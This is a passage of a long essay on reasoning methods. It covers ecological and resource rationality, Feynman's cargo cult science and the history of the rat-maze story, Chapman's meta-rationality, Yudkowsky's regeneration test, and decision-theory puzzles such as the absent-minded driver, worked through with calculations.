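| Neural network | 68% | 65% | 70% |
| Cues only | 66% | 72% | 59% |
| Base rates only | 66% | 59% | 72% |

Todd and Goodie conclude that ignoring base rates can be rational in the right environment. Their results support the weaker claim that ignoring them sometimes works almost as well as using them. The Bayesian strategy had the highest average in every column of the table, although the neural network beat it when both the base rate and the cue accuracy changed every 50 events. An organism that ignores base rates gets 72 percent in one kind of environment and 59 percent in the other, while the Bayesian strategy gets 74 percent in both. An organism that doesn't know which environment it is in should therefore use the Bayesian strategy rather than a specialized heuristic.

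### What the experimenters already knew

In all these studies, the researchers knew the environment and could see afterwards which method had suited it. Todd and Goodie set the rates of change themselves. In the twenty data sets, somebody had already picked cues that seemed relevant, and the new cases came from the same collections as the old ones. A test on 25 more American cities shows how well a rule works on new American cities, but not how well it would work on Indian ones.

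Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge that they tested how well heuristics generalize only by holding back part of each data set. They expect simple rules to survive some change in the environment because the most important cues tend to stay important, as April is likely to be rainy in northern places year after year. This is reasonable for small changes, but if the best cue stops working, take-the-best may do worse than its rivals, because the other cues can't override it. The portfolio study is a somewhat harder test, since markets can change between the months an investor learns from and the months when the money is invested.

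Stearns and Dreher (2016) report in *Todd and Gigerenzer Precis of Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* the biologist Peter Hammerstein's related concern that a heuristic that evolved for one environment may be misapplied in another.

### Choosing which rule to use

The main objection to ecological rationality is that an agent in a new environment still has to choose a heuristic. If the right choice depends on facts about the environment that the agent doesn't know, knowing that each heuristic is rational somewhere doesn't help much. Morton, in *Heuristics all the way up?*, argues that agents can use similar heuristics to make this choice, without any fixed formula for trading speed against accuracy. But those heuristics also work only in some environments, so the agent faces the same problem in choosing among them.

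One reply is that agents learn from feedback which heuristic to use. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto in which participants played bank consultants and judged which of two companies was more creditworthy, using six cues. They judged the first 24 pairs without feedback, and about 30 percent of their choices matched take-the-best. After that they got feedback. For one group, take-the-best was correct about 90 percent of the time, and for the other, a rule that added up all the weighted cues was correct about as often. Choices that matched take-the-best became more common in the first group and less common in the second, although nobody had told the participants about either rule.

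People can therefore adjust their strategy without instruction. But they had many similar cases, quick feedback and mistakes that did little harm. Learning can also be slow. Todd and Goodie describe experiments in which people predicted whether a blue or a green rectangle would appear. When the cue was also blue or green, people trusted it and ignored the base rates, probably because matching colours usually go together in everyday life. When the cue was a vertical or horizontal line, they used the base rates. They eventually learned to use the base rates with the coloured cue too, but they had 1,600 predictions in which to learn.

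The other reply, from researchers who study resource rationality, is that an agent should use the strategy with the best expected result after subtracting a penalty for the time and effort it takes. Suppose a correct decision about a heart attack patient is worth 100 points. The three questions give the right answer 80 percent of the time and take a minute, while a full set of tests is right 90 percent of the time and takes half an hour. If each minute of delay subtracts half a point, the questions are worth 79.5 points and the tests 75. If each minute subtracts only a tenth of a point, the tests are better, by 87 to 79.9. This gives one principle for choosing among heuristics and explains why the best choice changes with the circumstances.

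Todd and Gigerenzer object that weighing the benefits of thinking against the time and effort it requires can take more knowledge and computation than the original problem. Savage had a similar worry about the effort of computing a digit of pi. Defenders of resource rationality can answer that the agent doesn't have to do the full calculation. It can learn from experience how accurate and slow each strategy tends to be on problems with certain features, and then use those features to choose quickly.

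This makes the choice feasible, but the estimates still come from problems the agent has already faced. Keeping right still looks reliable and effortless to the driver coming off the ferry, so she will choose it again unless she has also learned to consider which country she is in.

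## Cargo cult science and the view that no method is enough

People often learn a rule by copying someone it has worked for, and they can easily miss a condition that its success depended on. The physicist Richard Feynman gave the best-known description of this mistake in *Cargo Cult Science* (1974), a commencement address at the California Institute of Technology. The writer David Chapman later built on the address to argue that no fixed method is enough.

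### Feynman's address

Feynman told the students about islanders in the South Seas who had seen aeroplanes land with goods during the war and wanted them to come back. The islanders made a kind of runway and lit fires along its sides. A man sat in a wooden hut with two pieces of wood on his head as headphones and bamboo bars sticking out as antennas. It all looked the way it had during the war, but no planes landed. Feynman thought much research on education and psychology was like this. The researchers "follow all the apparent precepts and forms of scientific investigation", but children's reading scores were hardly going up.

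Feynman said it would be difficult to explain everything these researchers lacked, but he named one thing, "utter honesty". A scientist should report whatever might make an experiment invalid, including other possible explanations of the result and how she ruled them out. This requires more than not lying. Feynman had heard an advertisement claim that Wesson Oil doesn't soak through food. That was true, but no oil soaks through food at the right temperature, and all oils, including Wesson, do at another.

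Physicists had fallen short of this standard too. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Later measurements rose gradually instead of jumping to the right value. According to Feynman, physicists who got a number far above Millikan's searched for a mistake and usually found a reason to discard the result, while those who got a number close to his didn't search as hard. Looking for mistakes is good practice, but they did it selectively.

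A psychology student at Cornell told Feynman about other researchers' finding that rats did A in circumstances X. She wanted to see whether the rats would still do A in circumstances Y. He advised her to repeat the first experiment in her own laboratory, so that she would know any difference came from the change to Y. Her professor refused, because somebody had already done that experiment.

Feynman's main example of good work was an experiment by "a man named Young", who had a long corridor with doors along both sides. Rats came in through the doors on one side and found food behind a door on the other. Young wanted them to learn to go to the third door along from wherever they started, but they went straight to the door where the food had been the time before. He painted the doors so that they looked and felt the same, but the rats could still tell them apart. Then he used chemicals to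 change the smell after each run, and covered the corridor so that the rats couldn't see the laboratory, but neither worked. Finally he discovered that the rats could tell where they were from the sound of the floor. He set the corridor in sand, and the rats had to learn to use the third door.

According to Feynman, later experimenters never mentioned Young's work and went on running rats in the old way. He thought they ignored it because it showed what an experimenter has to do to learn about rats, rather than anything about the rats themselves.

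### The source of the maze story

For years nobody could find Young's paper. *Feynman's Maze-Running Story*, an investigation by the writer Gwern Branwen, concludes that "Young" was probably Quin Curtis. For a master's thesis in 1931, Curtis covered a concrete floor with an inch and a half of sand, and the rats did much worse. He continued the work in a doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, where John Shepard had been studying "floor cues" for years. Shepard's rats had learned mazes of up to 29 units, and he suspected that their footsteps sounded different on different parts of the floor.

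Feynman therefore seems to have had the experiment roughly right but the name wrong. His account of what happened afterwards is less reliable. Shepard was a perfectionist who published almost nothing on floor cues apart from a note of about a page in 1929. When he submitted a long paper thirty years later, the journal's editor rejected it, believing that psychologists had long known about floor cues. Most researchers had no easy way to hear of Curtis's work, so they were not ignoring it.

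Psychologists weren't generally careless about cues either. In *The Analysis of Maze Learning*, Maier and Schneirla (1935) describe an experimenter who, in 1901, occasionally changed the sawdust on the floor of his maze to check which cues his rats were using. Marvin Minsky, who helped in B. F. Skinner's laboratory as a student in the 1940s, recalled that Skinner had replaced the open maze with a sealed, soundproof box. The story in the laboratory was that someone had found rats navigating by distant cues such as the appearance of the ceiling.

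The experiment shows how copying can go wrong, though Branwen isn't sure that floor cues spoiled much later research. An experimenter who built an exact replica of an earlier maze would also reproduce its noisy floor, and would conclude that the rats had learned the layout. A similar mistake happened decades later at Oxford, where rats that seemed to distinguish colours were smelling the paint.

### What the islanders were doing

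Lindstrom (2018), in *Cargo cults*, traces the term to a November 1945 article in a colonial news magazine, written by a resident of New Guinea who feared unrest. Anthropologists then applied it to many movements in Melanesia, the region that includes New Guinea, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Typically, a prophet with messages from ancestral spirits persuaded a community that social harmony and new rituals would bring "cargo", which could mean tinned food and tools, but also respect, salvation or freedom from colonial rule. Some movements began long before the Second World War. Around 1920, people near Vailala in Papua expected their ancestors to return on steamships loaded with goods. They drilled like soldiers and imitated Australian tea parties at tables decorated with flowers.

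In *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor* (2025), Ken Shirriff compared the popular story with early reports and found that the movements expected ships much more often than planes. Some of Feynman's details have support. In 1943 a patrol found a bamboo "wireless house" with a rope aerial, which villagers had built to receive news of Jesus's return, and magazines in the early 1970s reported that villagers had cleared airstrips. Shirriff suspects that the complete scene came from *Mondo Cane*, a sensational 1962 film that was showing in Los Angeles two months before Feynman's address. He can't prove that Feynman saw it, and he thinks the film-makers staged the scene.

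Many of the islanders believed that their ancestors had sent the goods and that Europeans were stealing them on the way, so they weren't simply confused about how airports work. In one story from the 1930s, Europeans changed the names on crates in the ships' holds. If the goods didn't arrive, believers took this as evidence of theft rather than of a faulty ritual. On the island of Tanna, followers of a figure called John Frum expected help from America, and in 1942 American forces did land in the islands.

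These errors do little to weaken Feynman's argument, because he used the islanders as an illustration, not as evidence about psychology. But the popular story makes the mistake look easier to spot than it usually is. Anyone who has used a radio knows that wooden headphones won't work, but a psychologist looking at a maze did not know what a working one should look like. The statistician Andrew Gelman notes in *Freakonomics, Nudge, etc* that the islanders had little contact with Western society, while many people who produce bad research are well connected in science and the media. The story also invites people to laugh at communities living under colonial rule, which is one reason Shirriff wants to drop it. Aubin (2025), in *Is Small Science Cargo Cult?*, still finds the comparison useful for research done on the margins of big science, which he sees as both imitation and a way for researchers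 to act for themselves.

### Copying a procedure without its conditions

The analogy can be stated without the islanders. A procedure works for one group because certain conditions hold. A second group copies the parts it can see, without those conditions, and can't tell its version from the original.

Sometimes the conditions are missing from the start, as in Feynman's story, but they can also happen to hold for a while. Shirriff notes that programmers use "cargo cult" for working code that someone has copied without understanding it. Such a program may run for years, but nobody knows which lines it needs or how those lines depend on the computer, so nobody can predict which changes would break it.

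Statistical significance is a good example, because the effect of a missing condition is easy to calculate. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 percent of the time. This figure assumes that they chose a single analysis in advance. Suppose the researchers in one field test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their experiments detect 80 percent of the true ones. In a second field, researchers use the same test, but each of them tries ten independent analyses and reports the best. The chance that a false hypothesis passes at least once is now:

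1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40

| | One planned analysis | Best of ten analyses |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses that pass | 80 | at most 100 |
| False hypotheses that pass | 45 | about 361 |
| Share of positive findings that are false | 36% | at least 78% |

The papers from the two fields could look identical, with the same test and the same threshold. The researchers in the second field may not know they are doing anything different if their teachers taught them to explore data by trying several analyses.

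### Why better equipment and understanding aren't enough

Chapman (2016), who trained in artificial intelligence research at MIT, asks what would cure this problem. In *Upgrade your cargo cult for the win*, he imagines that the islanders pave their runway, install modern radar and send their ground crew to Pittsburgh for training, and asks which of these improvements would make the planes come.

An airport can work with hardly any equipment, so better equipment isn't what matters most. Chapman once landed in Alaska on a dry river bed where someone had cleared the larger rocks and put up a shed the size of a closet. But a complete modern airport would be useless without people who could run it.

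Most people would say that the islanders lacked understanding. Chapman agrees that understanding would help a great deal, but he thinks people can often do something well without it. Few cyclists have an accurate idea of how a bicycle works, and he doubts that ground crews learn any deep principles of airport operation. Many good methods came from long trial and error, and nobody is sure why they work.

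This is true as long as conditions stay the same. A cyclist's skill would fail on a bicycle whose front wheel turned left when she turned the handlebars right. If she understood the mechanism, she would know at once what had gone wrong, though she would still need practice to ride it. Yudkowsky therefore considers it more important than Chapman does that a person could work out a rule again if she lost it.

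Chapman also thinks honesty is only part of the answer. He thinks the psychologists who ignored the maze experiment weren't dishonest but lacked curiosity about rats, and the courage to say that their apparatus might be faulty when this would mean a lot of dull work for no reward. He relies on Feynman's version of events. Since Curtis and Shepard published so little, the episode is poor evidence about other psychologists' characters. Chapman's general point is still plausible, because someone who is curious about how a rat finds its food has less reason to accept a convenient answer.

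### Learning from people who already know how

Chapman accepts imitation as the way every scientist starts, and he thinks the lucky ones gradually come to see the point of what they are copying. But imitation alone provides no feedback. Someone who had watched other people drive for years would still need a person in the passenger seat to notice her mistakes and tell her what to do instead.

He takes his account of how this works from the learning theorists Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger. They described learning as "legitimate peripheral participation" in a community of practice, which is a group of people who share a skilled activity. The newcomer participates by working alongside people who know what they are doing. Her participation is legitimate because they accept her and give her a role, and peripheral because she starts with simple tasks that are useful but do little harm if they go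 wrong. A new member of a research team might begin by preparing samples. The senior researchers have good reason to correct her, since their own results depend on her work.

Much of what she learns isn't in any manual. A laboratory may have a written protocol for a test, but everyone there knows a slightly different way of doing it. The local way may be better, or just easier. Chapman recognises that a community passes on its bad habits along with its good ones, and he thinks whole fields, including nutrition science, have norms that lead capable people to false conclusions.

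One of his arguments for membership is weak. He imagines islanders who have studied every manual and video until they can do a ground crew's job perfectly. Airlines still wouldn't land there because nobody has certified the airport, but that only shows what airlines require. Similarly, a chemist needs the approval of other chemists to get a job or a grant, but a reaction gives the same product whether or not she has it.

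### "There is no method: only methods"

Many published findings in psychology and medicine have failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. Reformers have responded with better rules, asking researchers to repeat studies more often, register their hypotheses and analyses in advance, publish negative results, report effect sizes, and stop treating the 5 percent threshold for statistical significance as decisive.

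Chapman expects these reforms to do a lot of good, but he thinks they keep the cargo cult's basic mistake of believing that some definite procedure will reliably bring the desired results. One problem is that people learn to satisfy any explicit standard without achieving its purpose, a tendency he calls Campbell's law. For example, a researcher whose employer counted registered studies could register hypotheses so obvious that they were bound to pass. The other problem is that a procedure someone can write down in advance suits routine work, whereas a scientist is trying to find out something nobody knows.

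The maze experiment supports him. Suppose ten laboratories registered the same experiment, ran it on hard floors and published every result. They would all find that rats can learn the maze but be wrong about how. Following rules about registration and repetition would not lead them to put down sand, because that idea depended on someone wondering what the rats could hear.

A reformer could reply that the new rules are meant to prevent false findings, not to produce discoveries. By that measure they are very effective. In the two-field example, going from ten analyses back to one planned analysis cuts the share of false findings from at least 78 percent to 36 percent. Chapman doesn't deny this, so his criticism applies only to people who think good rules are all a science needs.

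Chapman sums up his own view as "There is no method: only methods". "There is no method" is a slogan from Dzogchen, a branch of Buddhism that teaches many practices but claims no path to enlightenment. Similarly, Chapman thinks there are many excellent scientific methods but no single "Scientific Method" behind them. People can explain how and why a particular method works, and he considers it essential that they do. This is close to Norton's view that particular facts, not universal rules, make inferences good. But Norton wants to know which facts support an inference, while Chapman is more interested in the abilities a person needs to choose a method well.

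For some jobs, following the procedure is enough. A ground crew member who does what the rest of the crew does is fully competent, and nobody wants him to improvise. Chapman thinks scientists have to go through two stages. They first become loyal members of their field and master its methods. Later they start to see where those methods fail, and they change or replace them without giving them up altogether.

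### Meta-rationality

In *Meta-rational practices*, Chapman (2024) uses the term "meta-rationality" for what the scientist does at the second stage. He distinguishes it from "reasonableness", which is everyday good sense, and from "rationality", which is the use of formal rules to solve a well-defined problem, where a solution is either right or wrong. Someone who says they are late for work because the bus drivers are on strike has given a reasonable explanation, although no formal rule makes it correct. Meta-rationality covers the decisions surrounding a formal problem, such as whether to use a formal method, which one to use, and what to count as a possibility or an object.

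In one of Chapman's examples, epidemiologists have a neat model of a new disease, but religious groups are starting to oppose the measures against it. Nobody can put a meaningful number on how strong the opposition will become, so the model leaves it out. Even if the model's calculations are all correct, its predictions could be wrong by any amount. Chapman suggests that the epidemiologists ask whether they could turn the model into a qualitative one that would still help people decide what to do.

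*Making meta-rationality available*, a draft chapter of the same book, gives another example. A graduate student is analysing data on about a thousand species and has spent a week on a clever algorithm that avoids comparing every pair. The student's adviser asks how long it would take to compare them all. There are about a million pairs, and each comparison takes at most a thousand arithmetic operations, so a computer could do the roughly billion operations in about a minute, or a few hours at worst. The algorithm might well have worked, but the student didn't need it and wanted to graduate that year.

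The adviser helps the student draw lessons from this, such as trying the most obvious and stupid-sounding approach first. Chapman has many maxims of this kind, but he denies that anyone could write a technical manual for meta-rationality. Even with a definite rule for deciding when a method applied, someone would still have to judge when to apply that rule. He compares his book to a wilderness guidebook, which describes the landmarks and recommends equipment but can't plan every step.

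Chapman thinks the skill is largely tacit, meaning that people who have it can't fully put it into words. They learn it from mentors and from what Donald Schön called reflection-in-action, which means watching how a method is working while using it. He thinks an experienced person can do most of this in the background. She applies the usual method and stops to think again when something seems wrong. The agent with two hypotheses about the alternating coin never checked whether its method was working.

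### Evidence for the skill

Critics can reasonably complain that Chapman describes this skill without demonstrating it. He invented both the epidemiologists and the graduate student. He admits that "we simply don't know all that much about meta-rationality" and says the subject needs much more empirical study.

Chapman does give some real cases. Norman Heatley, who helped develop penicillin, invented an important method of chemical separation. He also designed machines to automate laboratory work, at a time when British university biologists didn't do such things. According to Chapman, people dismissed this as technician's work because Heatley hadn't discovered a law of nature. Chapman also cites management researcher Ruthanne Huising's study of promising managers who were given special training and shown how their whole companies operated. They had assumed that somebody was coordinating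 everything, but discovered that nobody was. About half left their jobs to work on reorganising their companies, although such work usually pays less.

Heatley's case shows that valuable scientific work can consist of inventing methods, and Huising's shows that people can learn to see problems that their jobs had hidden from them. Neither shows that one general skill produces such achievements, or that people who have it do better than people who don't. Good judgement is also easy to recognise once a project has succeeded. In another invented example, a team of programmers spends a long time arguing about what a "product" really is. Chapman says they may be laying the foundations of the system, but that even a team doing this well can seem to a newcomer to be wasting time. If so, a manager would find it hard to tell whether to interrupt.

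Chapman's best reply is that the evidence is scarce because scientists don't record it. A journal article presents reasoning that could have led to the result and omits the false starts and changes of plan along the way. He calls this rational reconstruction, a term from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. It makes results easier to check, but it hides the part of the work that Chapman wants people to learn.

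This explains why there is little evidence, but doesn't make up for the lack. Someone could train half of a group of similar teams in meta-rationality and see whether they later finished more projects than the rest or abandoned hopeless ones sooner. Nobody has run tests of meta-rationality comparable to those that Gigerenzer and his colleagues ran on simple heuristics. Until someone does, Chapman's claim that almost all supposed science is cargo cult science goes well beyond what he can support. The replication studies he cites suggest a smaller but still serious problem, that more than half of the published papers in some fields are wrong.

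### The dispute with LessWrong

Chapman has argued for years with members of LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky published many of his essays. They complain that he criticises a kind of rationality they don't believe in. On LessWrong, "rationality" usually means whatever reliably leads to true beliefs and to achieving one's goals. In that sense, a person who abandons a method because it doesn't suit the situation is being rational, and no further skill is needed. They can add that the failure of a practical method doesn't refute probability theory, which Yudkowsky treats as a law and not a tool.

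Part of this dispute is about the word "rationalism". Chapman uses it to mean the theory that formal rationality is all there is to thinking well, and he directs his criticism at that theory. He thinks formal methods are excellent where they apply, and says that meta-rationality includes using them. A LessWrong reader who chooses her methods carefully and drops them when they fail is already doing what he recommends.

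They still disagree about what happens when someone changes her model. Suppose a woman treats the flips of the alternating coin as independent, and then notices the pattern. A universalist would say she has moved closer to the ideal, because a universal prior gives some weight to alternation from the start. Chapman could answer that this is a rational reconstruction. It explains afterwards why the change was an improvement, but she didn't think of alternation by calculating anything.

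Both descriptions can be true. The universalist's account gives a more precise standard for judging the change than anything Chapman offers. But she couldn't have used it to find the pattern, and Chapman is right that finding it was the part she needed help with. He goes too far only if he concludes that the standard is mistaken.

Meta-rationality isn't a complete account of reasoning either. If a computer could in principle simulate everything a skilled person does, Putnam's argument would apply to her too. Someone with the simulation could build a sequence that defeated all her judgement, including the parts she can't put into words. Chapman can accept this, because he says only that meta-rationality may or may not rescue the project when rational repairs have failed.

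### How anyone could check the skill

A more serious worry is that nobody can check a skill that has no criteria. Chapman's basic norm is to consider the details of a situation in light of as much context and purpose as seems relevant. A person whose project fails can always say that she did this. An admirer can attribute her successes to meta-rationality and her failures to bad luck.

Chapman replies that the norm has content even though it isn't a formula. The epidemiologists would break it if they left out religious opposition only because they couldn't measure it, and the mistake would show up in their predictions. People practice other crafts without exact criteria too. Senior doctors can tell whether a junior doctor is ready to work alone, although no test covers everything they look for.

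This is a good answer for medicine, where doctors can see whether patients recover. It is less convincing when the experts' only credentials come from one another. Feynman described a director of a parapsychology institute who, on resigning, advised his colleagues to train only students who had shown they could get good results in tests of psychic powers. The institute had experienced teachers and a shared way of doing things, but if its members had followed his advice, they would have selected apprentices for agreeing with them.

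A community of practice therefore needs some test that its own members don't control, such as whether other laboratories can repeat its results, and the reformers' rules provide one. Chapman is right that a researcher couldn't learn from such rules to put sand under a maze. But without them, outsiders couldn't distinguish a researcher with excellent judgement from one who merely sounds wise.

Mentors and outside tests are hardest to find in an unfamiliar environment, because nobody has worked there before and the results that would show who has good judgement haven't come in. Chapman can only recommend general habits that people picked up elsewhere, such as watching for trouble and trying the simple thing first. Some of what they learned elsewhere will also get in the way. For example, a French driving instructor corrects his pupil until she keeps right without thinking about it. This habit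 keeps her safe in France, but in Britain, where traffic keeps left, she may keep right without noticing.

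## Deriving the rules again from deeper principles

People who learn a method by copying it often can't adapt it when conditions change. Yudkowsky thinks an agent should therefore be able to work out its rules again from more basic knowledge. In his essay *Truly Part Of You*, he suggests testing any belief by asking, "How would I regenerate this knowledge if it were deleted from my mind?"

### The regeneration test

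Yudkowsky compares this to computer scientist Drew McDermott's test for AI programs. A programmer might store the claim that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott suggested replacing a label with a meaningless code such as G1073 and seeing whether the program still looked impressive. Without the English labels, nobody could tell that the link was about happiness. Similarly, someone who believes that light is waves only because a physicist said so would have to ask the physicist again if they forgot. That person wouldn't have expected anything different if the physicist had said that light was made of little curvy things.

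Yudkowsky's best example is a shepherd who puts a pebble in a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and takes one out whenever a sheep returns. When the bucket is empty, all the sheep are home. An apprentice who has only memorised this routine won't know what to do if he accidentally drops in an extra pebble. If a ewe has a lamb in the pasture, the bucket will be empty while one animal is still outside, and he'll go home too early. Like the islanders in Feynman's address, he is copying something he doesn't understand, but his copy works until something changes. If he understood that the pebbles stand for animals outside the fold, he would take out the extra pebble and add one for the lamb. He could also improve the system, for example by using a plant Yudkowsky imagines, which drops a seed whenever a bird passes, to do part of the counting.

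The test becomes stricter as a person imagines forgetting more. Yudkowsky thinks he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again if he forgot every proof of it. If he forgot the theorem too, he is less sure he would notice that there was something to prove. But he thinks he could calculate the longest side of a right triangle from the other two, 3 and 4, if someone told him it was possible. If he forgot the idea of a proof, he would have to invent it from scratch, as someone once did, and he doesn't claim that he could.

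In *My Wild and Reckless Youth*, Yudkowsky describes a mistake he made by following a rule without knowing the reason for it. He had learned that a good hypothesis makes a bold prediction that could turn out to be false. So he predicted that neurologists would find neurons exploiting quantum gravity, but the phenomenon he wanted to explain remained as mysterious to him as before. He now thinks he should have asked whether his idea made any known fact more likely than "I don't know" did. It didn't, so he had no reason to believe it while he waited for the neurologists. This is one man's account of his own thinking, so it can't show that knowing Bayes' theorem would have saved him. He also says the rules he had learned helped him eventually give up the idea.

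People can't delete a rule from memory to test whether they could derive it again. One reader of *Truly Part Of You*, whose daughter asked how to solve a polynomial equation, worked from basic algebra to the quadratic formula but couldn't tell how much faint memories had helped. It is easier to test someone with a case that nobody has taught them, such as the lamb in the pasture.

Some knowledge also can't be derived from deeper principles. Another reader complained that no one can derive the Spanish word for "desk". Similarly, a driver can't work out from first principles that people in England drive on the left, but she can work out that she needs to find out which side they use.

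### Working out conditionalization from a plan

An agent can try to derive the standard framework's rules again. For example, an agent that has forgotten conditionalization might still have one deeper principle, which is to choose the policy with the best expected result, judged from the outset. A policy specifies in advance what the agent will do in each situation it might face.

Take again the agent that thinks its coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4. It will see one flip, and can then pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the next flip lands heads. At the outset, it gives two heads a probability of 0.26, two tails 0.26, and each mixed result 0.24. It has four policies to choose from:

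| Policy | Expected gain in cents |
|---|---|
| Buy only after heads | 0.5 |
| Never buy | 0 |
| Always buy | −1 |
| Buy only after tails | −1.5 |

The best policy is to buy only after heads. An agent that conditionalizes would do the same, because its probability for heads on the next toss would rise to 0.52 after a head and fall to 0.48 after a tail.

This is no accident. The expected result of a policy is a sum with one part for each thing the agent might observe. The part for observation E adds up, over all the hypotheses H:

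P(H and E) × utility of the act planned for E if H is true

Only the act planned for E appears in this part, so the agent can choose that act without considering the rest of the plan. P(H and E) equals P(E) × P(H given E). P(E) is the same whichever act the agent chooses, so leaving it out doesn't change which act is best. This leaves the act's expected utility, calculated with the probabilities conditionalization would have produced.

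An agent that knows this derivation can also see what the rule depends on. If E had probability zero, its part of the sum is zero for every act, so all plans for that case are equally good, which is why conditionalization gives no answer there. The derivation also assumes that what the agent plans to do after a tail doesn't affect what it gets after a head, and that no course of events contains the same decision twice. The second assumption can fail if the agent forgets things or someone copies it. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) reports the standard result that, for an agent that remembers everything, the best policy at the outset remains best at every later point.

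The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing a 2023 paper by Isaacs and Russell, points out another assumption, that an agent updates on E exactly when E is true. An agent that misreads three flips in ten doesn't satisfy it. If it has memorised "buy after heads", it will keep buying tickets. If it goes back to choosing a policy, it will notice that it can only plan for flips that look like heads. After such a flip, the chance of heads on the next one is 0.7 × 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.508. The ticket is worth less than 51 cents, so the agent should never buy. A careful Bayesian would get the same answer by conditionalizing on how the flip looked, but she has to know that the rule applies to appearances here.

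### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein invented a problem in which the same decision can come up twice. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

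If he plans always to exit he gets 0, and if he plans always to continue he gets 1. He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is:

4 × p × (1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 when p is 2/3. The p² comes from the trips on which he makes the same choice twice. Because of it, he can't divide the sum into separate parts for separate decisions, which is the step that led to conditionalization.

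The trouble starts when he reaches an exit and thinks again. Someone following the plan passes through the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. He now considers changing p for this exit and any later one. If he is at the first exit, he expects 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, he expects 4 − 3p. The weighted average is:

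3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

Schwarz (2008) notes in *The Absentminded Driver* that the driver's expected payoff is highest when p, the probability of continuing, is 1/3. It is then 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan, so the driver seems to have a reason to change his mind. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every exit averages only 1.

He has used two inconsistent assumptions. The figure of 3/5 is right only if he continued with probability 2/3 at the first exit. But if this reasoning leads him to continue with probability 1/3 now, it would have led him to do the same there, since everything looked the same. He is then at the first exit with probability 3/4. If he repeats the calculation with 3/4 he gets 1/2, and repeated corrections lead him to 4/9, which Piccione and Rubinstein show is the only value he wouldn't want to revise.

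He could instead let the probability of being at the first exit change with p, which makes the weighted average (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). This is highest when p is about 0.53. The numerator is twice his expected payoff from a trip, and the denominator is the average number of exits he reaches on a trip. He would therefore be maximizing his payoff per exit, although he wants to maximize his payoff per trip.

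| How he chooses | Probability of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Plan made in the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Highest payoff per exit | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Repeated correction | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Naive calculation | 1/3 | 1.00 |

### A calculation at the exit that agrees with the plan

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They start by observing that when the driver is at one exit, he can decide only what to do there, and that he will use the same reasoning at the other exit.

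Let q be the probability with which he continues at the other exit. He is then at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + q). If he continues with probability p at this one, his expected payoff is:

[p × (4 − 3q) + q × (4 − 3p)] / (1 + q)

Arbital's encyclopedia article *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* gives the rate at which the driver's expected payoff changes as p rises as (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). He should therefore certainly continue if q is below 2/3 and certainly exit if q is above 2/3. Neither choice matches what he thinks he does at the other exit. Only when q is 2/3 can he do the same at both exits without wanting to change, and this is the plan he made in the bar.

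Aumann and his colleagues have shown that the driver need not abandon his plan, but it is less clear that the calculation gives him a reason to follow it. When q is 2/3, exiting and continuing are both worth 1.6, so every value of p looks equally good. Schwarz asks how the driver could then be certain that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit.

If he can't randomize, the method gives no answer, because whichever choice he settles on, he will want to do the opposite. If he thinks he always continues, he is equally likely to be at either exit, so exiting now has an expected payoff of 2, while continuing gives him 1. If he thinks he always exits, he must be at the first exit, so he should continue now and take the second, for a payoff of 4. When he was planning in the bar, there was an answer, which was to keep going and sleep at the motel.

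The method can also give too many answers. With payoffs of 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel, a driver who thinks he always exits will exit, because he expects to take the second exit and get 0 if he continues. He gets 1, but would get 2 by always continuing, as someone choosing a whole policy from the bar would see immediately.

Piccione and Rubinstein answered their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). They don't see why the driver must treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. If he changes his mind now, they see no reason for him to believe he won't do the same at the next exit, which will look identical. They are still unsure how to resolve the paradox, but in their original paper they called it obvious that he ought to keep to the best plan. The dispute is mainly about how to reason at the exit, and the plan is the better guide there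 because it is simpler and still works when the driver can't randomize.

Few people forget which exit they have passed, but organisations often face the driver's problem. In 1957 the mathematician John Isbell interpreted such problems as involving many agents who share goals and instructions but can't tell each other what they have done. For example, a hospital might have to write one standing order for nurses who can't find out whether the previous shift has already given a drug. The hospital should choose the order that works best overall, and a nurse who departs from it has to consider that other nurses will reason as she does.

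### Probabilities that change without new evidence

*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger on the same road who is as forgetful as the driver but has no control over the car, which continues with probability 1/2 at each exit. At the start, he thinks the car will reach the end of the highway with probability 1/4. When he comes to an exit, he gives probability 2/3 to its being the first, so his probability of reaching the end rises to 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. He was certain from the start that he would come to an exit, so conditionalization would have left his probability at 1/4.

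Someone now offers him a $30 ticket at every exit, which pays $100 if the car reaches the end. Half the time the car leaves at the first exit and he loses $30. A quarter of the time it leaves at the second and he loses $60. In the remaining quarter his two tickets pay $200, for a gain of $140. His average gain is $5, so he should buy. He would break even at $33.33 a ticket, which is the fair price if the probability of reaching the end is 1/3.

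But if the seller allowed him only one ticket per trip, he would break even at $25, which fits a probability of 1/4. He can work out which tickets to buy under either arrangement by choosing a policy, but this doesn't settle what he should believe at the exit.

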